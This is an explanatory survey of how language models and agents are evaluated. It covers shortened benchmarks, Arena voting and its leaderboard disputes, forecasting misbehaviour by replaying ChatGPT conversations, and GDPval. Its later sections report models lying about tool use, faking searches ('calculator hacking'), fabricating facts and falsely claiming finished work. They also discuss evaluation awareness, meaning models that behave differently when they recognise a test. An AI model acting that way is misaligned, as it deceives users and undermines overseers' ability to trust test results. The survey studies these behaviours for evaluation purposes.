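Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is its discrimination, which is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. Suppose a weaker model has an ability of −0.5 and a stronger one 0.5. On a question with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, their chances of success are 38% and 62%, so either could easily come out ahead. On a question with *a* = 4 and the same difficulty, the chances are 12% and 88%, so that question alone separates the models fairly well. With *a* = 4 and *b* = 8, both models will almost certainly fail, and the evaluator learns nothing about which is better.

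Nobody can observe these values directly. Software estimates them from a table of which earlier models got which questions right, so someone must first pay to run those models on the full benchmark.

Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, used this approach to shorten MMLU, the general knowledge test, from about 14,000 questions to 100. They collected public results for 395 models, set aside a quarter of the models to check the method, and used the rest to estimate the values for each question. They allowed for several kinds of ability instead of one, because questions about law and physics may call for different strengths. They then sorted the questions into 100 groups with similar values and picked the most typical question in each group, called an anchor.

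A new model answers only the 100 anchors. Each anchor counts in proportion to the size of its group, so an anchor that represents 280 questions gets 2% of the weight. The 100 answers also give an estimate of the model's abilities, which the formula uses to predict the model's chance of answering each of the other 13,900 questions correctly. The final estimate combines the weighted score with these predictions. This estimate was off by about 2 points on average and almost never by more than 4. For a model that is right 70% of the time, a random sample would need about 330 questions to get the average error that low.

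Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues (2024), in *metabench*, had results for more than 5,000 models on six benchmarks, including MMLU. They first removed questions that more than 95% of the models got right. For each benchmark they then drew 10,000 random sets of 350 questions and kept the set that best predicted the full score. To shorten these sets further, they calculated each question's *Fisher information*, a measure of how much an answer narrows down a model's ability:

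information = *a*² × *P* × (1 − *P*)

A question is most informative when the model has an even chance of answering it correctly. A question that is informative about a weak model may therefore be useless for a strong one, so Kipnis and colleagues divided the range of abilities into bands and picked the most informative question for each band. This left 858 of more than 28,600 questions. Using all 858, they could predict a model's average score on the six benchmarks with a typical error of 0.58 points, and its score on a single benchmark with one of 1.24 points.

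The best random set of the same size predicted the average score with an error of 0.80 points, so most of the reduction in test runs came from redundancy among the questions rather than from careful selection.

### Testing the leaders more closely

Flash-HELM, a shortened version of HELM, varies the number of examples instead of choosing particular ones. Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, reasoned that people who read a ranking care much more about which model is first than about whether another is 31st or 34th. They test each model in rounds, on samples of 20, 50, 200 and 1,000 examples and finally on the full set. After each round, they work out the best rank the model could plausibly have, given the usual error at that sample size. If that rank is too low to justify a more precise test, they stop testing the model.

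Suppose a model ranks 30th after 20 examples, and ranks at that stage can be wrong by up to six places. The model is 24th at best, so it belongs in the lowest tier (20th and below) and needs no further rounds. On seven models not used to design it, the procedure gave nearly the same ranks as HELM with up to 200 times less computing. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* puts the saving at 100- to 200-fold. A model that might be the best still goes through every round, so the procedure saves no computing on the models readers care about most.

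Perlitz and colleagues also found that drawing a new sample of examples within HELM's scenarios barely changed the ranking of models, but drawing a new sample of the 16 scenarios changed it considerably. An evaluator who has to cut should therefore keep all the scenarios and test each with fewer examples. Even the full benchmark of 65,000 examples could not reliably separate the top two models.

A wider variety of questions also helps when the number of runs is fixed. HELM gives the model each question three times, each time with different worked examples in the prompt. Perlitz and colleagues got more stable results by using the same number of runs on three times as many questions, each asked once. Evaluators still need repeats to find out whether a model succeeds every time.

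### When new models are stronger than the old ones

These methods date from 2023 and 2024, and later tests have found that those that choose particular questions can become less accurate when the new models are stronger than the ones used to choose the questions. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) describes an experiment that used 30 weaker models to choose a tenth of the questions and then estimated the scores of the strongest 30% of models. Random sampling beat nearly every selection method, including anchors and the combined estimate from *tinyBenchmarks*. One method that corrects for sampling bias did about as well as random sampling. When the new models resembled the old ones, random sampling did clearly worse than careful selection.

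Maia Polo and colleagues had warned that a rapid rise in models' ability could cause such errors, and recommended updating the questions regularly. Their method worked on the newest quarter of the models they tested, but those were only slightly newer than the rest and probably not much stronger. The developer of a leading model has a harder problem, because a new release is often better than any model with recorded results.

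The formula suggests why selection fails there. A much stronger model will almost always correctly answer a question that the best models of 2024 had an even chance of getting right, so the question is no longer informative. When Wang and colleagues used *metabench* in 2026, all seven systems got nearly all of its MMLU questions right.

A compromise is to draw many random sets and keep the one that works best for a few known models, much as Kipnis and colleagues did in their first step. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) reports that this did better than more complex methods when full results existed for only five models, and about as well as the best of them when there were hundreds or thousands. Matching the sets to low-scoring models alone made the estimates worse, so the known models should include some strong ones.

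### Why agents are harder

*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that agent benchmarks can shrink only 2- to 3.5-fold without losing the ranking of agents. These benchmarks start with dozens or hundreds of tasks instead of thousands, so there is less to remove. Each remaining task requires a long and costly run, and a second run may end differently. Past results are also scarcer. Seven of the eight agent benchmarks used in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* had results for only 13 to 38 agents each.

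The tasks also overlap less. In these eight benchmarks, the average correlation between the results on two tasks was only 0.03 to 0.30, so solving one task did little to predict solving another. Noise from single attempts explains some of the low correlation, but a handful of anchor tasks still cannot represent the rest.

The saving comes from *medium-difficulty filtering*, which keeps only the tasks solved in 30% to 70% of earlier attempts. The reasoning is the same as for Fisher information, since *P* × (1 − *P*) is 0.25 for a task that half the agents solve and less than 0.05 for one that 5% solve. An evaluator needs full results from about five to ten agents to find these tasks, and about fifteen for the selection to be stable.

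On seven of the eight benchmarks, the filter removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, and the rankings from the remaining tasks had correlations of 0.90 to 0.98 with the full rankings. Random sets of the same size did almost as well on some benchmarks, but a single draw could produce a much less accurate ranking. On Online Mind2Web, the web-browsing test, the correlation ranged from 0.54 to 0.96 across draws, compared with 0.92 for the filter. The filter did not work on the eighth benchmark, SciCode, because only 4 of its 65 tasks were of medium difficulty.

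The cuts changed the rankings much less than they changed the scores. An example with 100 tasks shows one reason. Suppose every agent solves 30 of the tasks, none solves another 30, and the other 40 are of medium difficulty. Agent A solves 30 of those 40 and agent B solves 10, so their full scores are 60% and 40%. On the medium tasks alone they score 75% and 25%, which keeps A ahead of B but makes A's score too high and B's too low.

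An evaluator can try to correct the scores using results from earlier agents, but the correction works badly when the new agents differ from the old. With the best selection method for each benchmark, predictions explained 90% of the differences between agents' full scores when only one agent at a time was new. When the scaffold was also new, this fell to 65%, while the rank correlation fell only from 0.95 to 0.92. For a new scaffold on Online Mind2Web, the predicted scores were less accurate than guessing the average score. A short test of this kind may be enough to choose between two agents, but not to show that one meets a fixed standard, such as solving 95% of its tasks.

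The filter can also make an agent look cheaper to use than it is. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (Srinivasan and Menzies, 2026) found that on 48 tasks from SWE-bench, the software-repair test, an attempt at one of the hardest tasks cost $4.38 on average, compared with $2.59 for a medium one. Cost estimates based only on the medium tasks were therefore about 20% too low. A small random sample of tasks, used only to measure cost, removed almost all of this error.

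### Dropping the weaker candidates

A company choosing an agent doesn't need a complete ranking. It can use *successive halving*, which Srinivasan and Menzies adapted to agents whose tasks differ in cost:

1. Divide the money for the round equally among the candidates, and have each attempt new tasks until it has used its share.
2. Drop the half with the lower success rates.
3. Repeat with the remaining candidates until one is left or the budget runs out.
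4. Choose the agent with the best success rate among those the company can afford to use.

With 32 candidate agents and $320 per round, each agent gets $10 of testing in the first round. The 16 that remain get $20 each in the second, and the last two get $160 each in the fifth. Most of the testing therefore goes to agents that could still be chosen.

Srinivasan and Menzies tested this by replaying past results for 34 candidates on the 48 SWE-bench tasks. Running every candidate on every task would have cost about $5,400. They counted a choice as good if the agent was affordable and its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of the best affordable agent. Successive halving made a good choice 80% of the time for $354, or 6.6% of the full cost. Reaching the same rate cost $756 when all the candidates ran on randomly chosen tasks, and $655 with medium-difficulty filtering. Successive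 halving was the cheapest of the five methods compared on six of seven benchmarks, and it tied on the seventh.

These figures assume that the evaluator knows what each task will cost before running it, which is rarely true. Without that knowledge, successive halving was the cheapest on only four of the seven benchmarks. A "good" agent is also easy to find when a benchmark cannot separate the agents. On SciCode, no two agents differed significantly, so any affordable agent counted as good. On SWE-bench, even with a quarter of the full budget, the method found the most accurate affordable agent only 60.5% of the time, though its choices were on average just 1.4 points less accurate than the best.

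The uncertainty in the full benchmarks is a bigger problem. Srinivasan and Menzies ranked the agents on each benchmark by cost and kept only those that were more accurate than every cheaper agent. In the resulting list, called the accuracy-cost frontier, each agent costs more and scores higher than the one before. In 27 of the 35 steps from one agent to the next across the seven benchmarks, the gain in accuracy could have been due to chance. On SWE-bench, an agent that cost $34 to run scored 14.6 points below the leader, which cost $171, and even that gap was not statistically significant.

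A calculation shows why such large gaps can remain uncertain. Suppose two agents get different results on *m* tasks, and the same agent wins every time. If the agents were equally good, the chance of such a one-sided result would be 2 × (1/2)^*m*. This is 6.3% for five tasks and 3.1% for six, so an evaluator who uses the usual 5% threshold needs at least six such tasks to conclude that the agents differ. On a 48-task benchmark, six tasks make a gap of 12.5 percentage points. In practice each agent solves some tasks that the other fails, which makes the required gap larger.

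Forty-eight tasks are too few to tell whether the $34 candidate is as good as the leader. That also weakens the case for cutting agent benchmarks at all, because a shorter test that reproduces the full ranking will reproduce any differences due to chance too. Every step was significant on only one benchmark, USACO, a set of 307 programming problems.

### Stopping a run early

An evaluator can also keep all the tasks but stop runs early. In one run that *EarlyEval* describes, an agent made the correct one-line repair at step 23 and kept testing it until step 45. Someone who knew the right answer could have stopped the run at step 23 and recorded a success.

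*EarlyEval* trained two small statistical models on more than 21,000 past runs with known results, one to predict success and one to predict failure. After each step of a new run, the models estimate the outcome from signs such as how often the agent has repeated itself, which errors it has met and whether its tests have passed. Where a reference solution exists, they also use how closely the agent's work matches it. If either model is confident enough, the run stops and that model's prediction is recorded as the result.

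On SWE-bench Verified, with the confidence threshold at 95%, this method stopped about 35% of the runs early and correctly predicted the outcomes of 95% of those. It cut the number of steps by 26% and the amount of text the agents' models had to read by 33%. Each agent's score changed by 1.1 points on average, and the ranking of the 16 agents hardly changed. Lowering the threshold to 75% cut the steps by 63% but raised the average score change to 4.1 points.

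The method worked less well on two other benchmarks, one for command-line work and one for tool use. Success was hard to predict on both, so nearly all of the saving came from recognising failure. On the command-line tasks, the method saved about 25% of steps when the agent's language model was new, but only about 18% when its scaffold was new, because the scaffold largely determines what a normal run looks like.

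Early stopping may also understate the scores of the best agents. The predictions come from older runs, and a stronger agent may recover from a situation in which older agents failed. There is some evidence of this on the tool-use benchmark, where the top three agents lost between 1.2 and 2.2 points, compared with an average loss of 0.9. The losses did not change the order of those three, but they would matter to someone measuring how much a new agent had improved.

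### What a short test misses

Small samples miss rare failures first. A failure that occurs on one item in 1,000 should appear about 14 times in 14,000 random items, but has a 90% chance of not appearing at all in 100. Selecting informative items can make this worse, because both *metabench* and medium-difficulty filtering remove items that nearly every earlier model got right. If a new model fails one of those items, the short test can't reveal it. An evaluator looking for dangerous mistakes should therefore choose cases by how much harm a failure would do, even if almost every model passes them.

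Short tests are also easier to memorise. When Kipnis and colleagues trained three small models on the *metabench* questions, the models' scores rose by 6 to 8 points on those questions and by at most 3.3 points on a second set from the same six benchmarks. The team published both sets so that evaluators could switch between them, but a developer could train on both.

At best, a shortened test reproduces the full test's score, so any lack of realism in the full test carries over. Running 28,000 more questions through the API would not have revealed the lower scores that Wang and colleagues found in the chat products.

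## What do real conversations add to a test?

A test writer can include only the requests that come to mind. Real users send half a sentence, paste in a contract without asking anything, or ask for a fourth rewrite of a paragraph because the first three sounded stiff. Taking requests from real conversations makes a test more realistic and adds uses that its writer didn't think of. These conversations don't supply the right answers, so the evaluator still needs a way to judge the replies.

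### Public logs

Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built *WildChat*, a public log of conversations, by offering free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to anyone who agreed to let them collect and publish the conversations. Between April 2023 and May 2024 they gathered just over a million conversations in 68 languages, from about 205,000 IP addresses.

Visitors to such a site are probably not typical users. In a sample of the English conversations, 62% were requests for creative writing or help with writing, and 7% were for code. On ChatGPT itself, writing made up 24% of messages in June 2025. The two studies sorted requests differently and habits may have changed in between, but the gap is large. Software also flagged more than 10% of users' messages as toxic, mostly for sexual content. The site required no account, which may have attracted people who didn't want their names attached to such requests.

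Zhao and colleagues held back 14,743 conversations for WildBench, a benchmark of difficult tasks from real users. Researchers have since used the log for other benchmarks, including one on factual accuracy. Choosing hard requests helps distinguish strong models, but the results don't show how often a model fails in ordinary use. A model that fails on 40% of the hard requests might fail on 5% of everything people ask.

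Cleaning the log also changes what it represents. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) started from the 478,498 English conversations, dropped those with immediate refusals and those tagged as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable, and sampled 100,000 of the rest. This suits a study of everyday failures, but the sample can't show how a model handles the excluded requests. A newer version of WildChat runs to July 2025, but its later months contain huge traffic spikes that don't look like conversation. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) therefore used only conversations from before September 2024, so the cleanest part of the log is now more than two years old.

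### Votes between two anonymous answers

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, receives new requests every day, and the person who wrote each request judges the answers. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes the procedure. A visitor types a request and sees answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for A, B, a tie or "both are bad", and learns the models' names only after voting.

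Counting each model's wins would be unfair, because some models face stronger opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every model a hidden strength and makes the chance of winning depend on the difference between two strengths. On Arena's scale, which resembles chess ratings, the chance that people prefer A to B is

*P* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*s*B − *s*A) / 400))

where *s*A and *s*B are the two scores. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 100 points gives 64%. Software looks for the set of scores that makes the recorded votes most probable. If A beats B in 64% of votes and B beats C in 64%, the scores put A 200 points above C and predict that A would win 76% of votes against C, even if the two have never met.

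Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, argued that large companies had an unfair advantage in this ranking. They examined about two million votes on 243 models and found that Meta had tested 27 unannounced variants before releasing Llama 4. A company could test many variants privately and publish only the best score. Because every score contains some luck, the highest of many scores tends to be too high.

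To show this, they entered two identical copies of one model without telling Arena. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the difference was ordinary chance, since the margins of error, roughly 20 points either way, overlap. That is true, but a company that could publish either score would still choose 1,069.

The two sides disagreed much more about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues simulated it and reported about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena objected that these figures depend on how much the simulated variants differ, which Singh and colleagues had chosen. Arena estimated 11 points for the best of 50 variants with 3,000 votes each. A simple calculation gives a similar result. With a margin of error of 20 points, the best of 27 identical copies would score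 about 20 points too high on average, enough to raise its predicted share of votes against an equal model from 50% to 53%. An error of that size can move a model several places when scores are close, but it can't make a weak model look strong.

A company can gain more if its variants differ, because it learns which one voters like best. This is a problem only if voters' preferences are a poor guide to quality or if customers get a different model. Both concerns arose with Llama 4. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, Arena said Meta should have made clear that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena then added the version that Meta released to the public.

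Singh and colleagues also found that companies received very different amounts of data. Google and OpenAI each got about a fifth, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 29.7%. Arena disputed a related figure of about 9% for open models and gave 40.9% instead. The figures differ mostly because the two groups defined "open" differently. The 9% covers only models whose makers publish everything, and adding the 29.7% brings the total to nearly 39%.

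More Arena data can help a company train for the test. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena conversations in a model's training data from none to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 requests, scored by an LLM judge rather than human votes. So the experiment doesn't show how much a model would gain on Arena itself, but it suggests that a model can learn what scores well on this kind of test. Most of the team worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, as the paper discloses.

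Arena has changed some of its rules since then. According to LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, it has kept a public list of retired models since June 2025. Singh and colleagues had earlier counted 205 models that had almost disappeared from the voting, while Arena officially listed 47. Companies may still test several private variants and withdraw them, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026. But if Arena tested a model before release, it now marks the model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A copy that was lucky in its first 3,000 votes is no more likely than any other to be lucky in the next, so new votes remove the luck from the score, but not the advantage of having learned what voters like.

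Arena's method has also become more complicated. Since May 2026, Arena has counted votes from ordinary chats that it turns into comparisons partway through. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that these votes are biased towards the answer on the left and towards models from the company whose model wrote the earlier replies. Arena estimates both biases and corrects for them. Arena also has a financial interest in good relations with companies that buy evaluations. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Arena's paid evaluation service was earning at a rate of $100 million a year by June.

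A vote shows which answer someone preferred on reading it, but they may not have tried to use it yet. In the meal experiment, people preferred the explanations that left them worse at catching the AI's mistakes, and a confident wrong answer could win votes in the same way. For agents, Arena therefore assigns a model to each session at random and records what happens, such as whether the user approves the result, praises it or complains. These signs are proxies too. Until September 2026, agents earned credit on one of them for fixing a mistake after a user corrected them, but not for making no mistake.

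### Simulating a release

OpenAI's own records are much more recent than any public log. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used them to forecast how often a new model would misbehave:

1. Pick conversations at random from recent use of the old model, and cut each one off just after a message from the user.
2. Remove the old model's answer and everything that followed.
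3. Have the new model, called the candidate, write an answer in its place.
4. Search these answers for new kinds of misbehaviour, then have an LLM judge check each answer for every known kind. The share it flags is the forecast.
5. After the release, use the same judge on the candidate's real conversations and compare the rates.

If someone had asked the old model for a week of meals and then for a cheaper version, the candidate model would receive the first request, the old model's menu and the second request, and would write the cheaper menu.

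The team tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hate speech to falsely telling users that work is continuing in the background. They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026 (GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.4) and forecast the rate of each misbehaviour for the last three.

They compared the forecasts with OpenAI's usual safety test, which consists of requests that had made earlier models misbehave. That test covers only some of the 20 behaviours. For those behaviours, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them (92%), and the usual test in 7 (54%). Three of the usual test's six misses were on extremism, where it had found no failures in any model and so predicted no change. Without extremism, the simulation was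 right in 9 of 10 cases and the usual test in 7, which is a much less convincing lead.

Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, on which a rise from 1 to 10 counts the same as a rise from 10 to 100. But some behaviours are hundreds of times as common as others, so any method that can tell common from rare will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for assuming that rates would stay the same as GPT-5.2's.

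Overall, the simulation did not beat this assumption of no change, as the team had predicted it would. It was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average error, on the measure chosen in advance, was no lower. The table shows rates per 100,000 replies for some of the best and worst forecasts.

| Behaviour | Old model (GPT-5.2) | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
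| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Sexual content | 89 | 92 | 110 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do a sum while acting as if it had searched. The forecast rate was too low by a factor of 21. But the simulation correctly predicted that the rate of lying about tools would triple, which nobody could have inferred from the old rate.

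Williams and colleagues stress that the simulation beat the assumption of no change for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But this comparison covers only behaviours for which that assumption was badly wrong, and a developer can't know in advance which those will be. The team registered its original forecasts before GPT-5.4 came out, then improved the simulation and registered new ones after the release but before looking at the results. The original forecasts did not significantly beat either the old rates or the usual test.

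### Where the errors came from

A forecast can go wrong because the simulation differs from the real product or because people start asking for different things. To separate these causes, the team also ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release. Those requests match real use, so any difference from the actual rates comes from the simulated environment. Comparing this run with the one based on GPT-5.2's conversations shows the effect of the change in requests.

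The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the product, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects the main fault was software that generated answers differently from the live product, and says it has since fixed the problem. This fits what Wang and colleagues found when they sent the same questions through the API and the chat products.

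People's requests also vary within a single release. Rates of misbehaviour often changed more from week to week than from one model to the next, though updates to ChatGPT's hidden instructions may explain some of that. Using the most recent conversations would probably help.

Tools are harder to reproduce. If an agent deleted a file in the original session, the candidate needs a copy of the computer from before the deletion, and running an untested model on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. For about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's staff, the team had another language model simulate the tools' replies. A judge model then saw a real session and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. At first it chose wrongly only 11.6% of the time. After the team gave the tool simulator the original session, the code as it stood that day, examples of past tool replies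 and read-only access to network services, the judge's error rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A person who knew the code might have noticed more than the judge model did.

### When a model recognises a test

Realism also matters because a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*. A model that behaves well only under test will look safer than it is. Conversely, a model that takes a situation for a simulation may act badly because it expects no consequences.

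In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 746 transcripts to 12 models, some from tests and some from real use, and asked questions such as whether the conversation seemed to have arisen naturally. Given one transcript of each kind, the weakest models rated the test as more test-like about 76% of the time, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, did so about 89% of the time. Each company's newer models did this better than its older ones.

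In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether conversations were tests. It classed 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations as tests, along with about 5.1% of simulated ones and 99% to 100% of traditional tests. Exam-style questions and requests to save the answer as "solution.py" often gave the traditional tests away. The team also checked how often the model mentioned in its reasoning that it was being tested for good behaviour. This happened in 0.018% of real conversations and in 1.2% to 26.8% of the samples in two groups of tests designed to provoke misbehaviour.

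These results come from easy conditions, because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. In a real forecast, the earlier replies come from an older model. Li and colleagues found that how test-like a conversation seems depends partly on which model wrote it, even after they regenerated up to nine of the last messages.

A model that recognises a test doesn't always behave differently, but a good result becomes harder to trust. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a leading model because the model so often said it was being tested. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it, so the absence of such remarks doesn't show that the test went unrecognised.

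Developers have started comparing tests with real traffic. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often its model mentions being tested in safety tests and in real use. The rates were similar except in tests of jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules), where the model sometimes pointed out the trick, which would also be a good response in real use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) argues that if a model is suspicious because a task is strange, it should be just as suspicious when a real user brings the same task, so the test still represents real use.

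### Repeating the forecast with public data

Outsiders can't use OpenAI's records, so Sheahan and Carroll (*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, 2026) tried the method on about 100,000 WildChat conversations. They had five OpenAI models write new final answers and compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in ChatGPT. The forecasts for GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 were off by roughly threefold on average. In the main paper's version of this comparison, the average error was 2.4-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with recent private conversations.

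That is surprisingly good, given that the conversations were two to three years old, about two-thirds had no more than two messages from the user, and 3% were only a greeting. But some forecasts missed by much more than the average. Sheahan and Carroll report that 95% were within a factor of about 11, so a forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 could mean a true rate of 1 or 100. WildChat was also a modest guide to which of two models would do better on a given behaviour, with predictions based on it right 64% of the time.

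It did far worse on behaviours connected with agents, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task. Errors on six of these were about 37 times as large as on the rest. This figure is hard to reconcile with the study's average error of 3.6-fold across all misaligned behaviours, so a few extreme cases may account for much of it. Larger errors on agent behaviours make sense, because people in 2023 rarely had a chatbot that could search, run programs and work on its own for an hour.

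Sheahan and Carroll also had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat requests and asked GPT-5.4 to flag anything it considered misaligned. Eleven of these models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two methods ranked those models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.97. Sheahan and Carroll are unsure why. Ordinary conversations may reveal how a model would act when the stakes are high, or both scores may mostly reflect common faults such as inventing facts. If common faults explain the match, neither ranking provides much information about rare and serious failures.

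### How many conversations rare failures require

If a failure occurs in a fraction *r* of conversations, the chance that *n* random conversations contain none is (1 − *r*)^*n*, or approximately e^(−*rn*). This chance falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3, so an evaluator needs about 3/*r* conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. For a failure rate of 0.003%, that is about 100,000 conversations.

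One case is barely enough to estimate how often a failure happens, since a failure half as common or three times as common could also turn up once. Measuring the rate to within about 20% takes around 100 cases.

| Rate of failure | Conversations to see one case | Conversations to measure the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.003% | 100,000 | 3.3 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 1 billion |

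Someone also has to notice a failure that appears in the sample. Williams and colleagues assumed that their search would reliably find a new misbehaviour only if the sample contained at least ten examples. With 700,000 conversations, they could therefore rely on it only for behaviours with a rate of at least about 0.003%, although a behaviour one-seventh as common would probably appear in the sample at least once. The search would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, but that was the only new misbehaviour they knew of in ChatGPT during the period, and it was fairly common.

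The judge's mistakes matter more as failures get rarer. At a failure rate of 0.003%, 100,000 conversations would contain three real cases, but a judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would add ten false alarms. Using the same judge before and after release makes the two failure rates comparable, but both could be wrong.

OpenAI says its simulation can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. ChatGPT receives 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University, so a failure at that rate would happen about 12,500 times a day. Evaluators can measure somewhat rarer failures by sampling more heavily from risky conversations and then correcting for the oversampling. For the rarest and most harmful failures, they still need tests that deliberately provoke them, even though the model may recognise that it is being tested.

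### What the records leave out

OpenAI used only conversations from people who allow it to use their data to improve its models, and removed names and other identifying details. It left out temporary chats, business accounts, its own staff's ChatGPT conversations, API use and conversations with attached files. These exclusions protect privacy or reflect technical limits, but they may well remove the questions people find most sensitive, since people may choose temporary chats for those. The forecasts are also of little use for predicting how a model would behave in a company's own product.

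Publishing conversations raises harder privacy problems. Zhao and colleagues used software to remove names, telephone numbers and similar details, and replaced internet addresses with codes. They acknowledge that the codes and browser details could still let someone link conversations by the same person. If one message mentions a town, another a job and another an illness, the linked messages might together identify the person, even without a name.

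The user's side of a replayed conversation is also fixed. A better model might have asked a question at the start that sent the conversation in another direction, and people may bring harder problems to a model they trust more. The simulation tests only one new reply, so it can't show how a person and the candidate would influence each other over an hour. GPT-5.4 encouraged unhealthy emotional dependence at three times the forecast rate. The data don't show why, but dependence could build up over many exchanges. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found no clear improvement from simulating several turns. A simulated user could keep the conversation going, but the forecast would then also depend on how realistic that user was.

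Outside researchers can check very little of this, because they see neither the private conversations nor, usually, the model's full reasoning. The missing reasoning may matter less. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the judge, the average error on misaligned behaviours rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. Recent conversations are harder to replace, especially those with agents. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that developers check new public collections against their private data, so that outsiders know how far to trust the collections. WildChat has been checked this way only against OpenAI's models and traffic, and its conversations were with ChatGPT's models, so it may be a worse guide to other companies' products.

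## What do tests built from paid work measure?

A log of conversations shows what people ask for but doesn't include a good answer to compare the model's reply with. Paid work often comes with one, because a professional has already delivered what the client wanted. Two teams built benchmarks from such work in the autumn of 2025, and GPT-5 scored 39% on one and 1.7% on the other.

### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests OpenAI's models and their rivals on work that matters to the US economy. It covers 44 occupations whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year. These come from the nine sectors that each account for more than 5% of US output. Within each sector, the researchers picked the occupations with the highest total earnings among those that mainly involve computer work. They used GPT-4o to classify each occupation's tasks as digital or not, and an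 occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, with common and important tasks counting for more.

People from those occupations wrote the tasks based on their own work. They needed at least four years of experience and had 14 on average, and the team accepted fewer than one applicant in ten. Each task includes a request, often with files to work from, and the product the professional would hand over, such as a slide deck or a spreadsheet. Each task went through about five human reviews. OpenAI published 220 of the 1,320 tasks, five per occupation. The median published task takes a professional 5 hours and is worth $175 at ordinary wages.

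To grade a model, another expert from the same occupation reads the request and ranks the model's product against the professional's, with neither labeled. The score is the share of comparisons in which the expert judges the model's product at least as good as the professional's. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest score at launch, 47.6%. The comparison was not perfectly blind because Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

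Experts judge the whole product, so its appearance affects the score. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on layout, and GPT-5 on following instructions and calculating correctly. More than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 produced contained stray black squares. A longer prompt with instructions to turn files into images and inspect them removed the squares and raised GPT-5's win rate by 5 percentage points. A buyer who needs correct calculations might still prefer GPT-5 despite its worse layout.

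A product can also lose the comparison and still be usable. When other experts reviewed GPT-5 products that had lost, they rated about 29% as bad or worse, including 3% as catastrophic (a wrong diagnosis, for example). They thought 23% were better than the professional's after all, and most of the rest were acceptable but weaker.

The test leaves out much of what happens between a request and a finished product. The model gets all the information at the start and can't ask a question, show a draft or respond to comments. Some tasks represent weeks of work, during which a real client would see progress and might change the request. Patwardhan and colleagues also excluded work that needs private personal data, proprietary software or conversations with other people. In one experiment, GPT-5 did worse when they cut the requests to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find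 the data.

The 47.6% figure is more than a year old, so it is a poor guide to current models. OpenAI gave no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to an October 2026 article in EconoTimes. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* uses the 220 public tasks with a different scaffold and turns blind comparisons into chess-style ratings. Labellerr's *Claude Fable 5 vs Mythos 5* repeats Anthropic's figures of 1,932 for Claude Fable 5 and 1,890 for Claude Opus 4.8. On the usual scale, a 42-point lead means winning about 56% of comparisons. These ratings rank the models but don't show how often either one matches a professional.

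### The Remote Labor Index

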